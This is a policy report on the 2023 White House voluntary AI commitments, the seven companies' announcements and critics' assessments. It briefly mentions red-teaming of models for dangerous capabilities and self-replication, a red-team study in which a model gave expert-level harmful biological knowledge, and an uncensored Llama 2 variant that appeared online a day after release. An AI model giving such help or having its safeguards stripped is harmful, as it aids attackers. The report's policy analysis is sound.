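# The seven companies' announcements of the White House voluntary AI commitments, 21 July 2023

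## The commitments the seven companies signed

The White House voluntary AI commitments are eight pledges on how companies should test, protect and label their AI systems and report on them. Seven American companies made them on 21 July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They agreed the pledges with President Joe Biden's administration, which announced them that day and published the same list for all seven. Several of the companies also issued their own statements. No law required the companies to keep the pledges. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes them as the first major commitments that top AI companies made to governments.

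Each company sent one executive to the Roosevelt Room that afternoon. *Pool Reports of July 21, 2023* (David Smith, 2023) gives the White House's list. Microsoft sent its president, Brad Smith, OpenAI sent its president, Greg Brockman, and Amazon sent Adam Selipsky, who ran its cloud business. Google and Meta sent Kent Walker and Nick Clegg, their presidents of global affairs according to the official record on govinfo. Only Anthropic and Inflection sent their chief executives, Dario Amodei and Mustafa Suleyman.

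In the White House's *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Biden told the companies that they had to test their technology before release and publish the results, guard their systems against attack, and earn the public's trust, for instance by labeling AI-generated content. He cited social media as a technology that had done harm because it lacked safeguards. He called the commitments "real" and "concrete" but said that managing AI's risks would also require new laws, regulations and oversight.

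### How the pledges came about

Officials had been pressing for some of these commitments since the spring. In late April Anne Neuberger, the White House's chief cyber adviser, met executives from OpenAI, Microsoft and other companies on the sidelines of a security conference in San Francisco. According to FedScoop's *White House cyber adviser raises AI watermarking in private meeting*, Neuberger urged them to consider watermarking what their models generate, to be more open about training data, and to share what they learned about safety instead of competing on it. The July text included watermarking and sharing but not openness about training data.

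On 4 May Vice President Kamala Harris met four chief executives: Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google. The White House (2023) reported that they discussed transparency, ways to evaluate AI systems, and protection against attackers. These are roughly the subjects of the first six commitments. According to the White House's lists, only Amodei attended both the May meeting and the July event, although Biden said in July that most of the leaders from May had returned.

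The evening before the May meeting, a senior official told reporters that major AI companies had agreed to let thousands of people test their models at DEF CON, a large hacker convention. The official said the government was adapting a method that had worked well in cybersecurity (White House, *Background Press Call on New Artificial Intelligence Announcements*, 2023). One reporter asked whether the administration trusted the companies to check their own products, given the history of social media. The official answered that the companies had an important responsibility, and that the meeting was partly about how they would fulfil the pledges they had already made.

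Bloomberg Government's *Biden Vows to Stay ‘Vigilant’ on AI as Firms Unveil Safeguards* (2023) reports that "months of behind-the-scenes lobbying" followed. The administration consulted 20 other governments on the commitments. It was also drafting an executive order on AI but gave no details in July.

### The eight commitments

The White House published the pledges in two versions: a fact sheet summarizing them for the press, and the full text, in *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). OpenAI reprinted the full text in its own announcement. The full text is the better guide to what the companies agreed to because it contains conditions and exceptions that the fact sheet lacks.

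**Red-teaming.** The first commitment concerns red-teaming, which means testing a system by deliberately trying to make it fail or cause harm. A tester might pose as someone who wants to build a weapon and see how much help the model gives. The companies promised to develop a detailed red-teaming program for every major public release of a new model within scope, using independent experts as well as their own staff. They agreed to give significant attention to five areas:

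- biological, chemical and radiological risks, such as a model making it easier to design or obtain a weapon
- cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, with the proviso that these skills also help defenders and that a company might reasonably keep them in a system
- the effects of connecting a model to other systems and tools, including its capacity to control physical equipment
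- the capacity of a model to copy itself
- societal risks, such as bias and discrimination

The companies also promised to publish their red-teaming and safety procedures and to keep researching how AI systems reach decisions and how to make those systems harder to misuse.

The companies did not promise to act on the test results in any particular way. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, point out that the companies did not specify how the results would affect the decision to release a model, or whether outside experts would test the final version or an earlier one. So a company could find a serious problem, report it and release the model anyway without breaking the pledge as written. The companies also did not agree on a common set of tests, as the law firm WilmerHale noted in *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023).

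**Information sharing.** Under the second commitment, the companies "work toward" sharing information with each other and governments about safety risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. Each company must establish or join a forum or similar mechanism for developing and adopting shared safety standards. The White House gave one example of such a standard, the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency. The wording on disclosure is looser. The forum "can facilitate" the exchange of information on new capabilities and threats, but no company has to report a given incident, and there is no deadline for setting up the forum.

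**Security.** Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who copies them can run the model. In the third commitment, the companies agreed to treat the unreleased weights of models within scope as core intellectual property. This means limiting access to people whose jobs require it, keeping the weights in a suitably secure environment, and running a program to detect insider threats, meaning employees or contractors who might steal or leak them. The standard for the insider program is the protection a company already gives its most valuable trade secrets, so a company that protects those secrets poorly could meet it with less effort than a careful one.

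The fourth commitment covers flaws that outsiders find after release. The companies promised to set up bounties, contests or prizes for people who responsibly disclose weaknesses, or to add AI systems to their existing bug bounty programs, which pay outsiders who find and report flaws. Software companies had long used bounties for security holes. The commitment extends them to "unsafe behaviors", so a way of getting a model to give dangerous instructions could qualify as well as a way of breaking into a server.

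The fifth commitment is meant to help people recognize AI-generated sound and pictures, and it lets the companies use watermarking, provenance data, or both. Watermarking puts a detectable signal into the content itself. In audio, the signal may be a series of high-frequency sounds that software can detect but people cannot hear, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Beyond Watermarks*. Provenance data is information attached to a file that records how it was made and what made it. C2PA, the industry standard for provenance data, uses cryptography to encode where a file came from, and its developers compare it to a nutrition label, according to MIT Technology Review's *Why Big Tech’s watermarking plans are some welcome good news* (2024). The commitment does not require C2PA or any other standard.

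The mark should identify the service or model that made the content but need not identify the user. The companies also promised tools, or interfaces that other programs can call, for checking whether content came from their own systems. Someone with a suspicious picture might have to try several companies' tools, and negative results from all of them would not prove that the picture was real. The companies agreed to work with standards bodies on a more general framework.

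The watermarking commitment does not cover text. It also excludes audiovisual content that people can easily tell from reality, or that a company designed to be recognizable as its own, such as the default voice of an AI assistant. It applies only to systems that a company introduces after developing its watermarking system, and the companies set no date for developing one.

In the sixth commitment, the companies agree to publish a report for each significant new model release within scope. The report should cover safety evaluations, important limitations, effects on fairness and bias, and adversarial test results, although companies may withhold findings on dangerous capabilities if publishing them would be irresponsible. The last two commitments are much more general. In the seventh, the companies promise to prioritize research on societal risks, support their trust and safety teams, advance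 privacy and protect children. In the eighth, they agree to support AI development for problems such as climate change, cancer and cyber threats, back training for students and workers, and help citizens understand the technology.

### Which models the pledges covered

A scope clause near the top of the full text says that where the commitments mention particular models, they apply only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". It gives five examples of that frontier: OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and, for images, OpenAI's DALL-E 2. Those commitments therefore did not cover these five models or any others on the market on the day of the announcement.

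If one of the seven companies had released a new language model in early 2024 that matched GPT-4 but did not surpass it, the July text would not have required the company to red-team the model, protect its weights, offer bounties for its flaws or publish a report on it. This would have been true even if the model had been the most capable the company had ever built and had millions of users. The company would still have had to join a forum and support research on societal risks, because the second, seventh and eighth commitments do not depend on particular models.

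A model slightly better than GPT-4 is a harder case, because the companies did not settle what "current" means. If it refers to July 2023, the threshold is fixed, and more and more new models will exceed it as the technology improves. If the frontier moves with each release, a model that beats GPT-4 but trails a rival's latest product is exempt, and the duties at any given time apply mainly to the company developing the most capable model yet. The examples in the clause fit the first reading somewhat better, since they tie the frontier to "currently released models".

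They also gave no measure of "overall" power. A model built for biology might be more dangerous in that field than GPT-4 and still be weaker overall, which would put it out of scope. The clause gives no example for audio, although the watermarking commitment covers it. When eight more companies joined in September, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) replaced the industry frontier with each company's own most advanced model.

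### Duration and enforcement

In a one-sentence expiry clause, the companies state that they "intend" to stand by the commitments until regulation on "substantially the same issues" takes effect. The clause sets no end date and gives no one the job of deciding when a regulation is similar enough. It also doesn't specify whose regulations count, so a company could argue that a state or foreign law had released it from a pledge. Wang and colleagues note that the commitments were not undone when a later administration rescinded Biden's executive order on AI.

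The text provides for no inspections, deadlines or penalties. Wang and colleagues call the lack of any mechanism to monitor the pledges, or to inform the public about them, a "key design flaw". Apart from the model reports, the companies did not promise to publish evidence of what they had done, so a company might have an excellent insider-threat program that no outsider could confirm. O'Brien and Miller (2023) noted at once, in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft*, that some commitments called for third-party oversight without detailing who would do the auditing.

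The White House responded that more would follow. Its chief of staff, Jeff Zients, said in Michigan Public's *The White House and big tech companies release commitments on managing AI* (2023) that the government would use "every lever" it had to enforce the commitments, and that it also needed legislation. He did not specify what those levers were. The introduction to the full text describes the pledges more frankly, as "only a first step" toward binding obligations.

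### Where the fact sheet goes further

The fact sheet gives a more generous impression of the pledges than the text the companies signed. The differences are clear from the copy of that text in AGORA, an online collection of AI governance documents (*Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023).

| Subject | Fact sheet | Full text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Systems to test before release | The companies' "AI systems", without restriction | Major releases of models above the industry frontier |
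| Sharing information | A commitment to share it | A commitment to "work toward" sharing, and to set up or join a forum |
| Release of model weights | Only when intended and after considering security risks | No rule on intentional release |
| AI-generated content | "Content" of any kind | Audio and visual content, with exceptions |
| Bias and discrimination | Research, plus a promise to roll out AI that mitigates these dangers | Research and general efforts to manage risks |
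| Duration | Not mentioned | Until similar regulations come into force |

The wording on content misled people the same day, when DW's *AI* (2023) reported that the marking system would include text. It is unclear why the companies left text out. Ee and O'Brien mention technical barriers as one possible reason and warn that AI-written disinformation campaigns could remain a concern. Text watermarks exist in research. In one method that the Council on Foreign Relations describes, the developer makes the model slightly more likely to use a random set of words and word fragments, which leaves a statistical trace. The trace can show that a passage came from that particular model, but not whether a passage is AI-written in general.

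The difference over model weights matters most for Meta, which had released some of its most advanced models for anyone to download and modify. Most of the other companies were more reluctant to do this. Under the full text, Meta had to guard its weights against theft and leaks until it published them, which it could do whenever it liked. The fact sheet adds that a company should consider the security risks before publishing, but it doesn't say what the company should do if those risks are high.

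## What each company announced on 21 July 2023

OpenAI, Amazon, Google, Inflection and Microsoft published announcements on their own websites. Anthropic and Meta gave statements to the press. According to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Meta and other tech firms sign onto White House AI commitments*, a White House official told reporters that the commitments would in some cases change what the companies were doing. The announcements give few examples of such changes. Most describe existing work or repeat earlier promises. Microsoft's is the most specific because the company added a 13-page paper with its own commitments, two of which have deadlines.

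### OpenAI and Amazon

OpenAI published the White House's full text below a short introduction, in which it promised to "continue to pilot and refine" ways of governing highly capable models and to keep investing in research that could inform regulation, "such as techniques for assessing potentially dangerous capabilities". One such technique might measure how much a model helps an untrained person plan a cyberattack. OpenAI presented both promises as a continuation of current work and gave no budget or date for either. It gave no plans for particular products, such as its image generator DALL-E 2. Anna Makanju, its vice president of global affairs, described the commitments as a contribution to the laws that policymakers around the world were considering.

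OpenAI reprinted the commitments in full, so its readers could see the scope clause and the exceptions. But some of the White House's wording was then mistaken for OpenAI's. The Verge's *Meta, Google, and OpenAI reveal their safety plans following White House summit* credited OpenAI with the rule on detection tools and the exemption for the voices of AI assistants, although both applied to all seven companies.

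Amazon listed the eight headings almost word for word and wrote that it "welcomes" them. Its use of "welcomes" rather than the stronger "commits" matters little, because the post opens with Amazon joining the government and other companies "to commit" to safe AI. Amazon also said plainly that the pledges concern future models more powerful than any already released. It left out the detail under the headings, including the exceptions to the watermarking commitment.

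The rest of Amazon's post is largely about products it already sold. These include CodeWhisperer, a programming assistant that scans code for security flaws, and SageMaker Clarify, which measures bias in models. Amazon also described how its Titan models filter out hate speech and violent content. Readers can learn little from these features about how Amazon would keep pledges that did not cover its existing models.

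Amazon's AI Service Cards come closer to the sixth commitment. Amazon introduced them in 2022 to tell customers what an AI service is for, where it falls short and how Amazon designed it. Amazon did not promise to add the safety evaluations and adversarial test results that the commitment requires.

### Google and Inflection

Google also wrote mainly about work it had already done. *Our commitment to advancing bold and responsible AI, together* listed the AI Principles Google had published in 2018, a recent framework to help organizations secure AI systems, and the extension of its bug bounty programs to AI. Google added that its AI forecast floods and answered medical questions with more than 90% accuracy. Those examples fit the eighth commitment, on using AI for society's problems, so Google could present that work as well under way.

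Google's two fairly concrete promises were to take part in the red-teaming exercise at DEF CON in August and to build watermarking and metadata into its latest generative models "soon". Neither was really new. The White House had announced the DEF CON exercise in May, and The Verge noted that Google had pledged similar labeling earlier in the year.

Google's watermarking promise may still go further than the full text of the commitments, which lets a company wait until it has a model above the industry frontier. Google referred to its "latest generative models" without that condition. It also announced a tool for Google Search that shows where an image first appeared online. This could help someone check a picture with no watermark, such as one made with software from a company outside the agreement.

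Google pledged to continue exchanging information and best practices with the other companies. It did not mention sharing these with governments, which the second commitment also covers. It promised regular progress reports but did not mention protecting model weights.

Inflection AI, the startup behind the chatbot Pi, took a much more anxious tone. In *The precautionary principle* (2023), it warned that without "real guardrails and new technical advances", an AI might quickly surpass people "at every conceivable cognitive task" sometime in the next decade. None of the other announcements contains a comparable warning. Inflection also complained that AI safety had been stuck in "ideas and meetings", and called the White House agreement a small first step.

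Inflection AI named three pledges and linked to the full list. The first was to "red-team everything", which its safety team and outside experts were already doing. The second was to be honest about its product's weaknesses. Inflection already kept a public list of these, and said a paper on the safety of its systems was coming. The third pledge, the only one entirely about the future, was that the company "will share" key findings about risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards.

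Inflection also asked legislators to ban AI and chatbots from electioneering, since the 2024 American election would be the first in the era of generative AI. It did not say how its own chatbot would handle political questions in the meantime. It hoped the voluntary measures would eventually lead to comprehensive regulation.

### Microsoft's 14 commitments

In Microsoft's *Our commitments to advance safe, secure, and trustworthy AI*, Brad Smith endorsed all eight White House commitments and wrote that the company was "independently committing to several others". Microsoft (2023) listed 14 commitments in a separate paper, *Voluntary Commitments by Microsoft to Advance Responsible AI Innovation*, dated 19 July, two days before the White House event. Eight of the 14 go beyond the White House's list. The other six roughly match it: red-teaming, a forum, marking AI-generated content, cybersecurity,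 exchanging information about threats, and documenting what systems can and cannot do.

**Testing and training.** Microsoft treated its own models differently from OpenAI's, which it sold through its Azure cloud service. It promised that at least one outside expert would test, before release, any highly capable models it trained itself, including for dangerous capabilities. For OpenAI's models, it would refer customers to whatever test results OpenAI published. For high-risk applications built on a model, the testers had to be independent of the product team but could be Microsoft employees.

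Microsoft also promised to write a safety plan before it began training a highly capable model, covering precautions during training. The White House commitment on red-teaming applies to public releases, so a company could train a model for months before the commitment required any testing. Microsoft did not promise to publish its plans or to stop training if the precautions failed.

Microsoft also promised "safety brakes" for highly capable models that control critical infrastructure, meaning that such a system would have to be able to disengage or shut down if it behaved in unintended ways. Microsoft saw the cloud operator as a second layer of protection that could step in separately.

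**Security and information sharing.** Microsoft would encrypt model weights "where applicable", in storage and in transit, so anyone who copied the files would also need the key. It would watch for unauthorized access by insiders and outsiders. It already had a bug bounty program.

Microsoft's promise to exchange information about threats is less firm in the explanation than in the heading above it. Microsoft writes in the heading that it "will participate" in an approved exchange with governments and other companies, but in the explanation it is only "supportive of exploring" suitable ways to do this.

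The plan for a forum is more definite. Microsoft named Alphabet (Google's parent company), Anthropic and OpenAI as its partners. They would work with the White House to find or create a body that recommends standards for testing emerging risks. Third parties would have to be able to check whether a company met those standards. The partners would update the White House on their progress at the end of 2023. The same four companies founded the Frontier Model Forum a week after the date on Microsoft's paper.

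**Marking images.** Microsoft said that Microsoft Designer and Bing Image Creator would automatically attach signed C2PA data to every image when they made it. The company expected to finish the engineering by the end of 2023. It had announced the feature in May at Build, its developer conference. The commitment's heading refers to audio-visual content, but the plan covers only images.

The two dates stand out because the shared commitments set no dates. Axios' *White House gets AI firms to take safety pledge* (2023) reported that the White House also could not give a timeline for reports or outside checks on the companies' progress.

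Microsoft promised an annual transparency report on how it governs its AI, with case studies, but did not say when the first would appear. Unlike the model reports in the White House text, a company-wide report could also cover products built on weaker or older models, through which many people would encounter AI.

Microsoft also agreed to follow the NIST risk management framework throughout the company and to attest to this in its contracts with customers. That may give the promise more force than a White House pledge, since a customer might be able to act on a false statement in a contract. Microsoft urged the government to require similar statements from vendors that sell AI to federal agencies for critical decisions, and suggested doing so by executive order.

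Microsoft made two smaller commitments on academic research. It said it would invest more in giving outside researchers access to its models, but did not name a sum. It also said it would explore joining a pilot for the National AI Research Resource, a planned public program to give researchers the computing power and data that AI work needs.

**Laws and public bodies.** In three of the commitments, Microsoft promised only to support something that the government would have to create. The most far-reaching is a licensing regime for highly capable models, with a new regulator to run it. Developers of models above a certain threshold would have to:

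- notify the regulator before large training runs
- assess the risk of dangerous or unexpected capabilities
- have internal and external experts test the model at several points before release
- limit how they release the model according to the risks they found
- keep monitoring it afterwards

Operators of the data centers where these models run would also need licenses, and would have to meet cybersecurity and physical security requirements. The regulator would first have to set the threshold. Microsoft suggested basing it on a model's capabilities or on the computing power used to train it, and thought a capabilities test would remain useful for longer. It wanted the rules to cover only a small number of very advanced models, not existing ones. Like the White House's scope clause, this would have excluded everything Microsoft was selling at the time. Microsoft had already set out the proposal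 in May in a white paper called *Governing AI*.

The second is a "know-your-customer" rule, which Microsoft borrowed from banking, where banks must verify who their customers are and watch for suspicious transactions. In Microsoft's version, a developer would have to know which cloud its model runs on, and for sensitive uses, the company dealing directly with a customer would have to know who that customer is. Cloud companies might also have to report any use of computing power large enough for a major training run. Microsoft admitted it had not worked out which company should collect and keep the customer data.

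The third is a national registry of high-risk AI systems. The federal government would run it as a public website that plainly describes where each system is used and what protects the people it affects. Microsoft cited Amsterdam's register of the city's algorithms as a model. It offered to help write a template and share it with customers, but did not promise to publish such descriptions of its own systems before a registry existed.

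Microsoft could keep all three commitments by arguing for the policies, even if Congress never acted. The commitments are useful evidence of what the company wanted from government, but they did not oblige it to change its own products.

### Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic does not seem to have published a blog post on 21 July. Plushcap's *July 2023 Summaries* (2023), an index of company blogs, lists three Anthropic posts, dated 11, 25 and 26 July. The company did issue a short statement, which CNET received by email, according to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon Pledge AI Safety and Security at White House*. "We all need to join in a race for AI safety," Anthropic wrote. It promised more specific plans "in the coming weeks" on cybersecurity, red-teaming and responsible scaling, which means matching safety measures to a model's capabilities. The Verge called Anthropic the "least descriptive"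 of the companies.

Details on two of the three subjects followed within days. On 25 July, Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) recommended "two-party control" for every system involved in building and running advanced models. Under this rule, nobody has permanent access to critical systems. Employees get access for a limited time, after giving a colleague a reason they need it. This is stricter than the White House commitment, which would let an authorized employee work alone. Anthropic was still putting the rule into practice.

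The next day Anthropic described its research on biological weapons risks in *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023). Biosecurity experts had spent more than 150 hours trying to get harmful information out of its model, using a version without the monitoring tools that protect the public product. The model sometimes produced accurate, detailed, expert-level knowledge, and larger models were more capable. Anthropic judged that the help to an attacker was probably small but growing fast, and that the danger could become real within two to three years. It also found that training changes and output filters reduced the risk, and it had already added these to its public model.

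The project had taken six months, so the July commitments cannot have prompted it, but it may have partly influenced them. Anthropic wrote that it had been pleased to "advocate for" and join the commitments, and its *Red teaming and model evaluations* later specified that the company had supported including red-teaming. The 26 July post also describes a trial process for telling governments and other AI companies about risks of this kind, which is a step toward the second commitment.

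Anthropic warned in the same post that people might extract dangerous biological capabilities from sufficiently capable models if developers released the models' weights. Meta had released the weights of its language model Llama 2 on 18 July, three days before the White House event, and made it free for researchers and most businesses.

Meta's announcement was a statement by Nick Clegg. Bloomberg Government and The Verge both describe it as a statement, and neither mentions a Meta blog post. FedScoop quotes it at the greatest length. Clegg said that Meta was pleased to make the commitments. He called them an important first step and said they would "create a model for other governments to follow". He added that tech companies "should be transparent about how their systems work" and collaborate with governments, academics and civil society.

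The statement, as quoted, contains no promise about a particular product or practice. Clegg did not discuss when Meta would release model weights. He also did not mention protecting unreleased weights, although those of the first Llama model had leaked in March, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. The Verge reported that Meta had agreed to let the public test its model at DEF CON.

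### How the announcements compare

The table covers only what each company announced in its own name on 21 July. The full text of the commitments applied to all seven companies, including any parts a company did not mention.

| Company | Red-teaming | Information sharing | Security | Watermarking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Full text, plus research on assessing dangerous capabilities | Full text: "work toward" sharing | Full text only | Full text only |
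| Amazon | Heading only | Heading only: "work toward" sharing | Heading, plus existing security practices | Heading only |
| Google | Existing tests, plus the DEF CON exercise | Will keep sharing with other companies | Existing framework and bug bounties; weights not mentioned | Watermarking and metadata "soon" |
| Inflection | Existing tests by staff and outside experts | "Will share" key findings with companies and governments | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
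| Microsoft | Outside experts for its own future models; OpenAI's results for OpenAI's models | A forum with three other companies; open to a threat exchange | Encrypted weights, monitoring, existing bug bounty | C2PA data on images from two services by the end of 2023 |
| Anthropic | Plans "in the coming weeks" | Not mentioned | Plans "in the coming weeks" | Not mentioned |
| Meta | Not mentioned | Companies "should" collaborate | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

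Inflection's wording on information sharing is the strongest. A company that discovers its model can help someone build a weapon and tells nobody can still argue that it is working toward sharing if it has joined a forum and attended the meetings. Inflection could not easily argue this, because it wrote that it "will share" such findings. However, the word "key" leaves it some discretion, and it may have been paraphrasing the White House text loosely.

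The companies' red-teaming commitments differ mainly in who does the testing. A business that used GPT-4 through Microsoft's cloud would depend on OpenAI's tests of the model, because Microsoft promised outside testing only for models it trained itself. If OpenAI missed a problem, Microsoft might still catch it in one of its own high-risk applications, but perhaps not in something a customer had built.

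Microsoft's promise on watermarking was the easiest for an outsider to check, because anyone could make a picture with Bing Image Creator in January 2024 and look for the C2PA data. Google said only "soon", which gave outsiders no date to check. OpenAI gave no plan for marking its images.

The security promises were much harder to check. Outsiders cannot see whether Microsoft has encrypted a set of model weights, or who inside a company can open the files. Bug bounties are an exception, because a company has to advertise them to attract researchers, but Google and Microsoft already had theirs before the announcement.

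## How observers judged the pledges in the summer of 2023

Most commentators in July and August 2023 welcomed the commitments but said they were not enough. They disagreed about how much the companies had conceded and whether voluntary pledges would lead to laws or replace them.

Nearly all observers judged the White House's list, not the companies' own announcements. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, gave OpenAI's post one line in *AI #22*, writing that it "offers no further color". O'Brien and Miller reported that some of Microsoft's promises went beyond the White House's but did not assess them. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, quoted OpenAI's post in *AI Safety Newsletter #16*, but only the expiry clause, which applied to all seven companies.

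### Whether the pledges changed anything

The online education company DeepLearning.AI thought the companies could keep most of the pledges without much effort, and named watermarking as the only exception. In *AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines*, it pointed out that many established companies already hired outsiders to test their systems, and that some published papers on the risks of their research. Jake Denton of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, told the Daily Caller News Foundation that everything would "continue on essentially as normal" while the administration celebrated the pledges as a victory.

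The White House official who briefed reporters had claimed only that some of the commitments would change what the companies did, and FedScoop reported no examples. Mustafa Suleyman of Inflection offered one after the White House event. He said that letting red-teamers try to break a model, and then sharing their methods with rival developers, was "a pretty significant commitment", according to the Macau Daily Times article *Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other tech firms agree to AI safeguards*. Sharing is more likely to have been a real change than testing, which Inflection was already doing. But both Suleyman and Inflection's announcement made the promise sound firmer than it is in the full text.

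A pledge to continue an existing practice may still be useful if the company might otherwise drop it. Mowshowitz made roughly this argument about reporting flaws. He wrote that companies would want to hear about flaws anyway but could easily neglect the work without deciding to, and that having to answer to the White House would help. There was recent evidence that safety work could shrink. Brandie Nonnecke, founding director of a technology policy lab at UC Berkeley, said in Tech Brew's *The problem with Big Tech’s voluntary AI safety commitments* (2023) that companies had been cutting their trust and safety teams, which Nonnecke took as a reason to distrust the pledges.

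Two academics quoted in VentureBeat's *White House got AI firms to agree to voluntary safeguards* saw some value in the pledges as a change in how companies work. Paul Barrett of New York University welcomed the promise to test models before release instead of waiting for problems to emerge in public use. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser on AI, said that even voluntary efforts taught organizations how to set themselves up to govern AI. Both also saw a place for legislation.

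Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, was more impressed by who had signed. He wrote in CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) that the seven companies included most of those with the expertise and supercomputers to build a frontier system.

Denton was right about the short term, at least for the commitments on particular models, because the scope clause exempted all models already on the market. Observers could still only guess whether anything would change for the next generation of models.

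### Whether anyone could enforce them

Three advocacy groups praised the White House and then asked for binding rules. In Accountable Tech's *Statement on Big Tech Companies’ Commitment to Voluntary AI Safeguards* (2023), its director, Nicole Gill, called voluntary safeguards "no substitute" for executive and legislative action. Gill wanted companies to be required to prove their products were safe before deploying them. In Common Sense Media's *Statement on White House Commitment to Managing the Risks* (2023), James Steyer cited the history of social media, saying that many companies had offered "lip service" and then put their profits first.

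The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) noted that the White House had not explained how anyone would hold the companies accountable. But EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) understated the pledges. It listed "exploration" of bug bounties and "research into" watermarking, whereas the companies had promised to set up bounties or similar rewards and to use watermarks or provenance data.

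Fist asked for a way for companies to prove that they had kept a particular commitment, a narrower request than calling for a law. He worried most about security, because a company can adopt a measure on paper without carrying it out well enough to reduce the risk. For instance, a company could limit access to its model weights to people whose jobs required it, as promised, and still give access to hundreds of people.

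Morar and Trivedi (2023), in *How Tech Companies Can Make Recent AI Commitments Count*, went into more detail about what such a system would need. David Morar and Prem Trivedi worked at New America's Open Technology Institute, a policy group. They gave the companies some credit for "reasonably detailed statements of intent" and suggested three additions:

- target dates for watermarks and public reports, since a company racing its competitors otherwise has little reason to put transparency first
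- interim reports, independent audits and penalties, which companies and civil society groups would design together
- a permanent role for advocates and academics, whom the companies had agreed to consult only at their own discretion, while developing safety standards

The complaint about dates applies least to Microsoft, whose two deadlines Morar and Trivedi did not discuss.

Other critics objected to how the White House had reached the agreement. Amba Kak, director of the AI Now Institute, a research group, called the process "a closed-door deliberation with corporate actors". She said a wider public debate would raise issues that companies would almost certainly not volunteer to address because doing so might hurt their business models. In an NPR story, Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Emory University, said companies should be part of the conversation but should not lead it. The White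 House had been holding listening sessions with civil rights and union leaders, but the July text contained promises only from companies.

The administration described the pledges as a first step. Jeff Zients, the White House chief of staff, called them "a good start" but "just a start" and said that what mattered now was carrying them out. According to Transport Topics' *Amazon, Six Other Companies Commit to AI Safeguards*, he also expected a "next round of commitments" as the technology changed. He and other officials said the government would struggle to keep up unless Congress passed stricter rules and gave regulators money. Biden promised more executive action within weeks. In September, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described the pledges as "one immediate step and an important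 bridge to government action".

This is a fair answer to Gill and Steyer, since the administration agreed with them that laws had to follow. It is a weaker answer to Fist, Morar and Trivedi, because the companies could have agreed to dates, audits and proof of compliance without Congress, and the White House could have asked for them in the same negotiations.

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act might have given the pledges some force. It lets the commission, the main US consumer protection agency, act against unfair and deceptive business practices. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine pointed out in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) that the commission had previously treated some broken public promises as violations. A company that promised to red-team its models and then skipped the tests might therefore face a case.

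The threat would be greatest for specific promises, because it would be easier to show that Microsoft had failed to attach C2PA data to its images than that a company had failed to "work toward" sharing information. Nonnecke and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, did not expect much from the pledges themselves, but both also saw the commission as an effective regulator. It had opened an investigation into OpenAI that month.

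### What the pledges left out

In an analysis published by GovAI, Shaun Ee and Joe O'Brien focused on decisions the companies had avoided, such as when to release a model's weights for anyone to download. The fact sheet says that companies should do this "only when intended", but Ee and O'Brien found no explanation of how a company should decide. Supporters of open release argue that it makes developers more accountable and lets many outsiders help find flaws, while opponents worry about misuse. Companies also have commercial reasons to release weights or to withhold them. Ee and O'Brien were not surprised that the seven had failed to agree, because Meta's practice differed so much from that of most of the others.

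Paul Scharre of CNAS called the same line "a gaping hole" and noted that an uncensored version of one Llama 2 variant had appeared online within a day of the model's release. Fist wrote that many of the safety and security commitments would become much less valuable if companies could release frontier models openly, because someone who has a model's weights can train it further and bring back dangerous behavior that the developer had suppressed.

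Open release also complicates the commitment on reporting flaws. When a model runs on a company's servers, the company can fix a flaw for every user at once. With a model like Llama 2, users may have to patch their own copies, and Michael Depp, also of CNAS, warned that a careless report could alert attackers.

Mowshowitz was more hopeful about the line on model weights, which he thought laid the groundwork for telling companies, particularly Meta, not to release them. But he was relying on the fact sheet's wording, which the full text does not contain.

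The companies had also not said how red-teaming results would affect a release. Ee and O'Brien noted that they had not even said whether senior staff had to see the results first. The Center for AI Safety similarly criticized the companies for not promising to hold back a model that crossed a "red line" of dangerous capabilities. According to Mowshowitz's summary of his views, Jeffrey Ladish wanted them to commit in advance to a sensible response if testers found a capability that threatened human existence. An advance commitment would help because by the time of the tests the company has already paid for the model and may have a rival close behind.

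The third omission was text, which the watermarking commitment did not cover. Caleb Withers of CNAS called this a missed opportunity, since the most powerful systems mainly produced text. He also cautioned that people can usually defeat a watermark by paraphrasing a passage or editing an image, so including text would not have stopped a determined propagandist. The Center for AI Safety overlooked the exclusion and told its readers that the pledge would help distinguish AI output from human writing.

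Senator Mark Warner, the Democratic chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, thought the pledges covered too few models. In a letter to Biden, which Warner's office published in *Warner Calls on Biden Administration to Remain Engaged in AI Regulation* (2023), he accepted that they could "materially reduce" some risks but said less capable models could cause the most frequent harm, partly because more people used them. He asked for the pledges to cover these models and for new pledges against abuses such as sexual images made without the subject's consent, social scoring and real-time facial recognition.

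Leading AI companies had also told Warner's committee that they would not know how best to alert the government to suspected intrusions or to foreign attempts to make malware with their tools.

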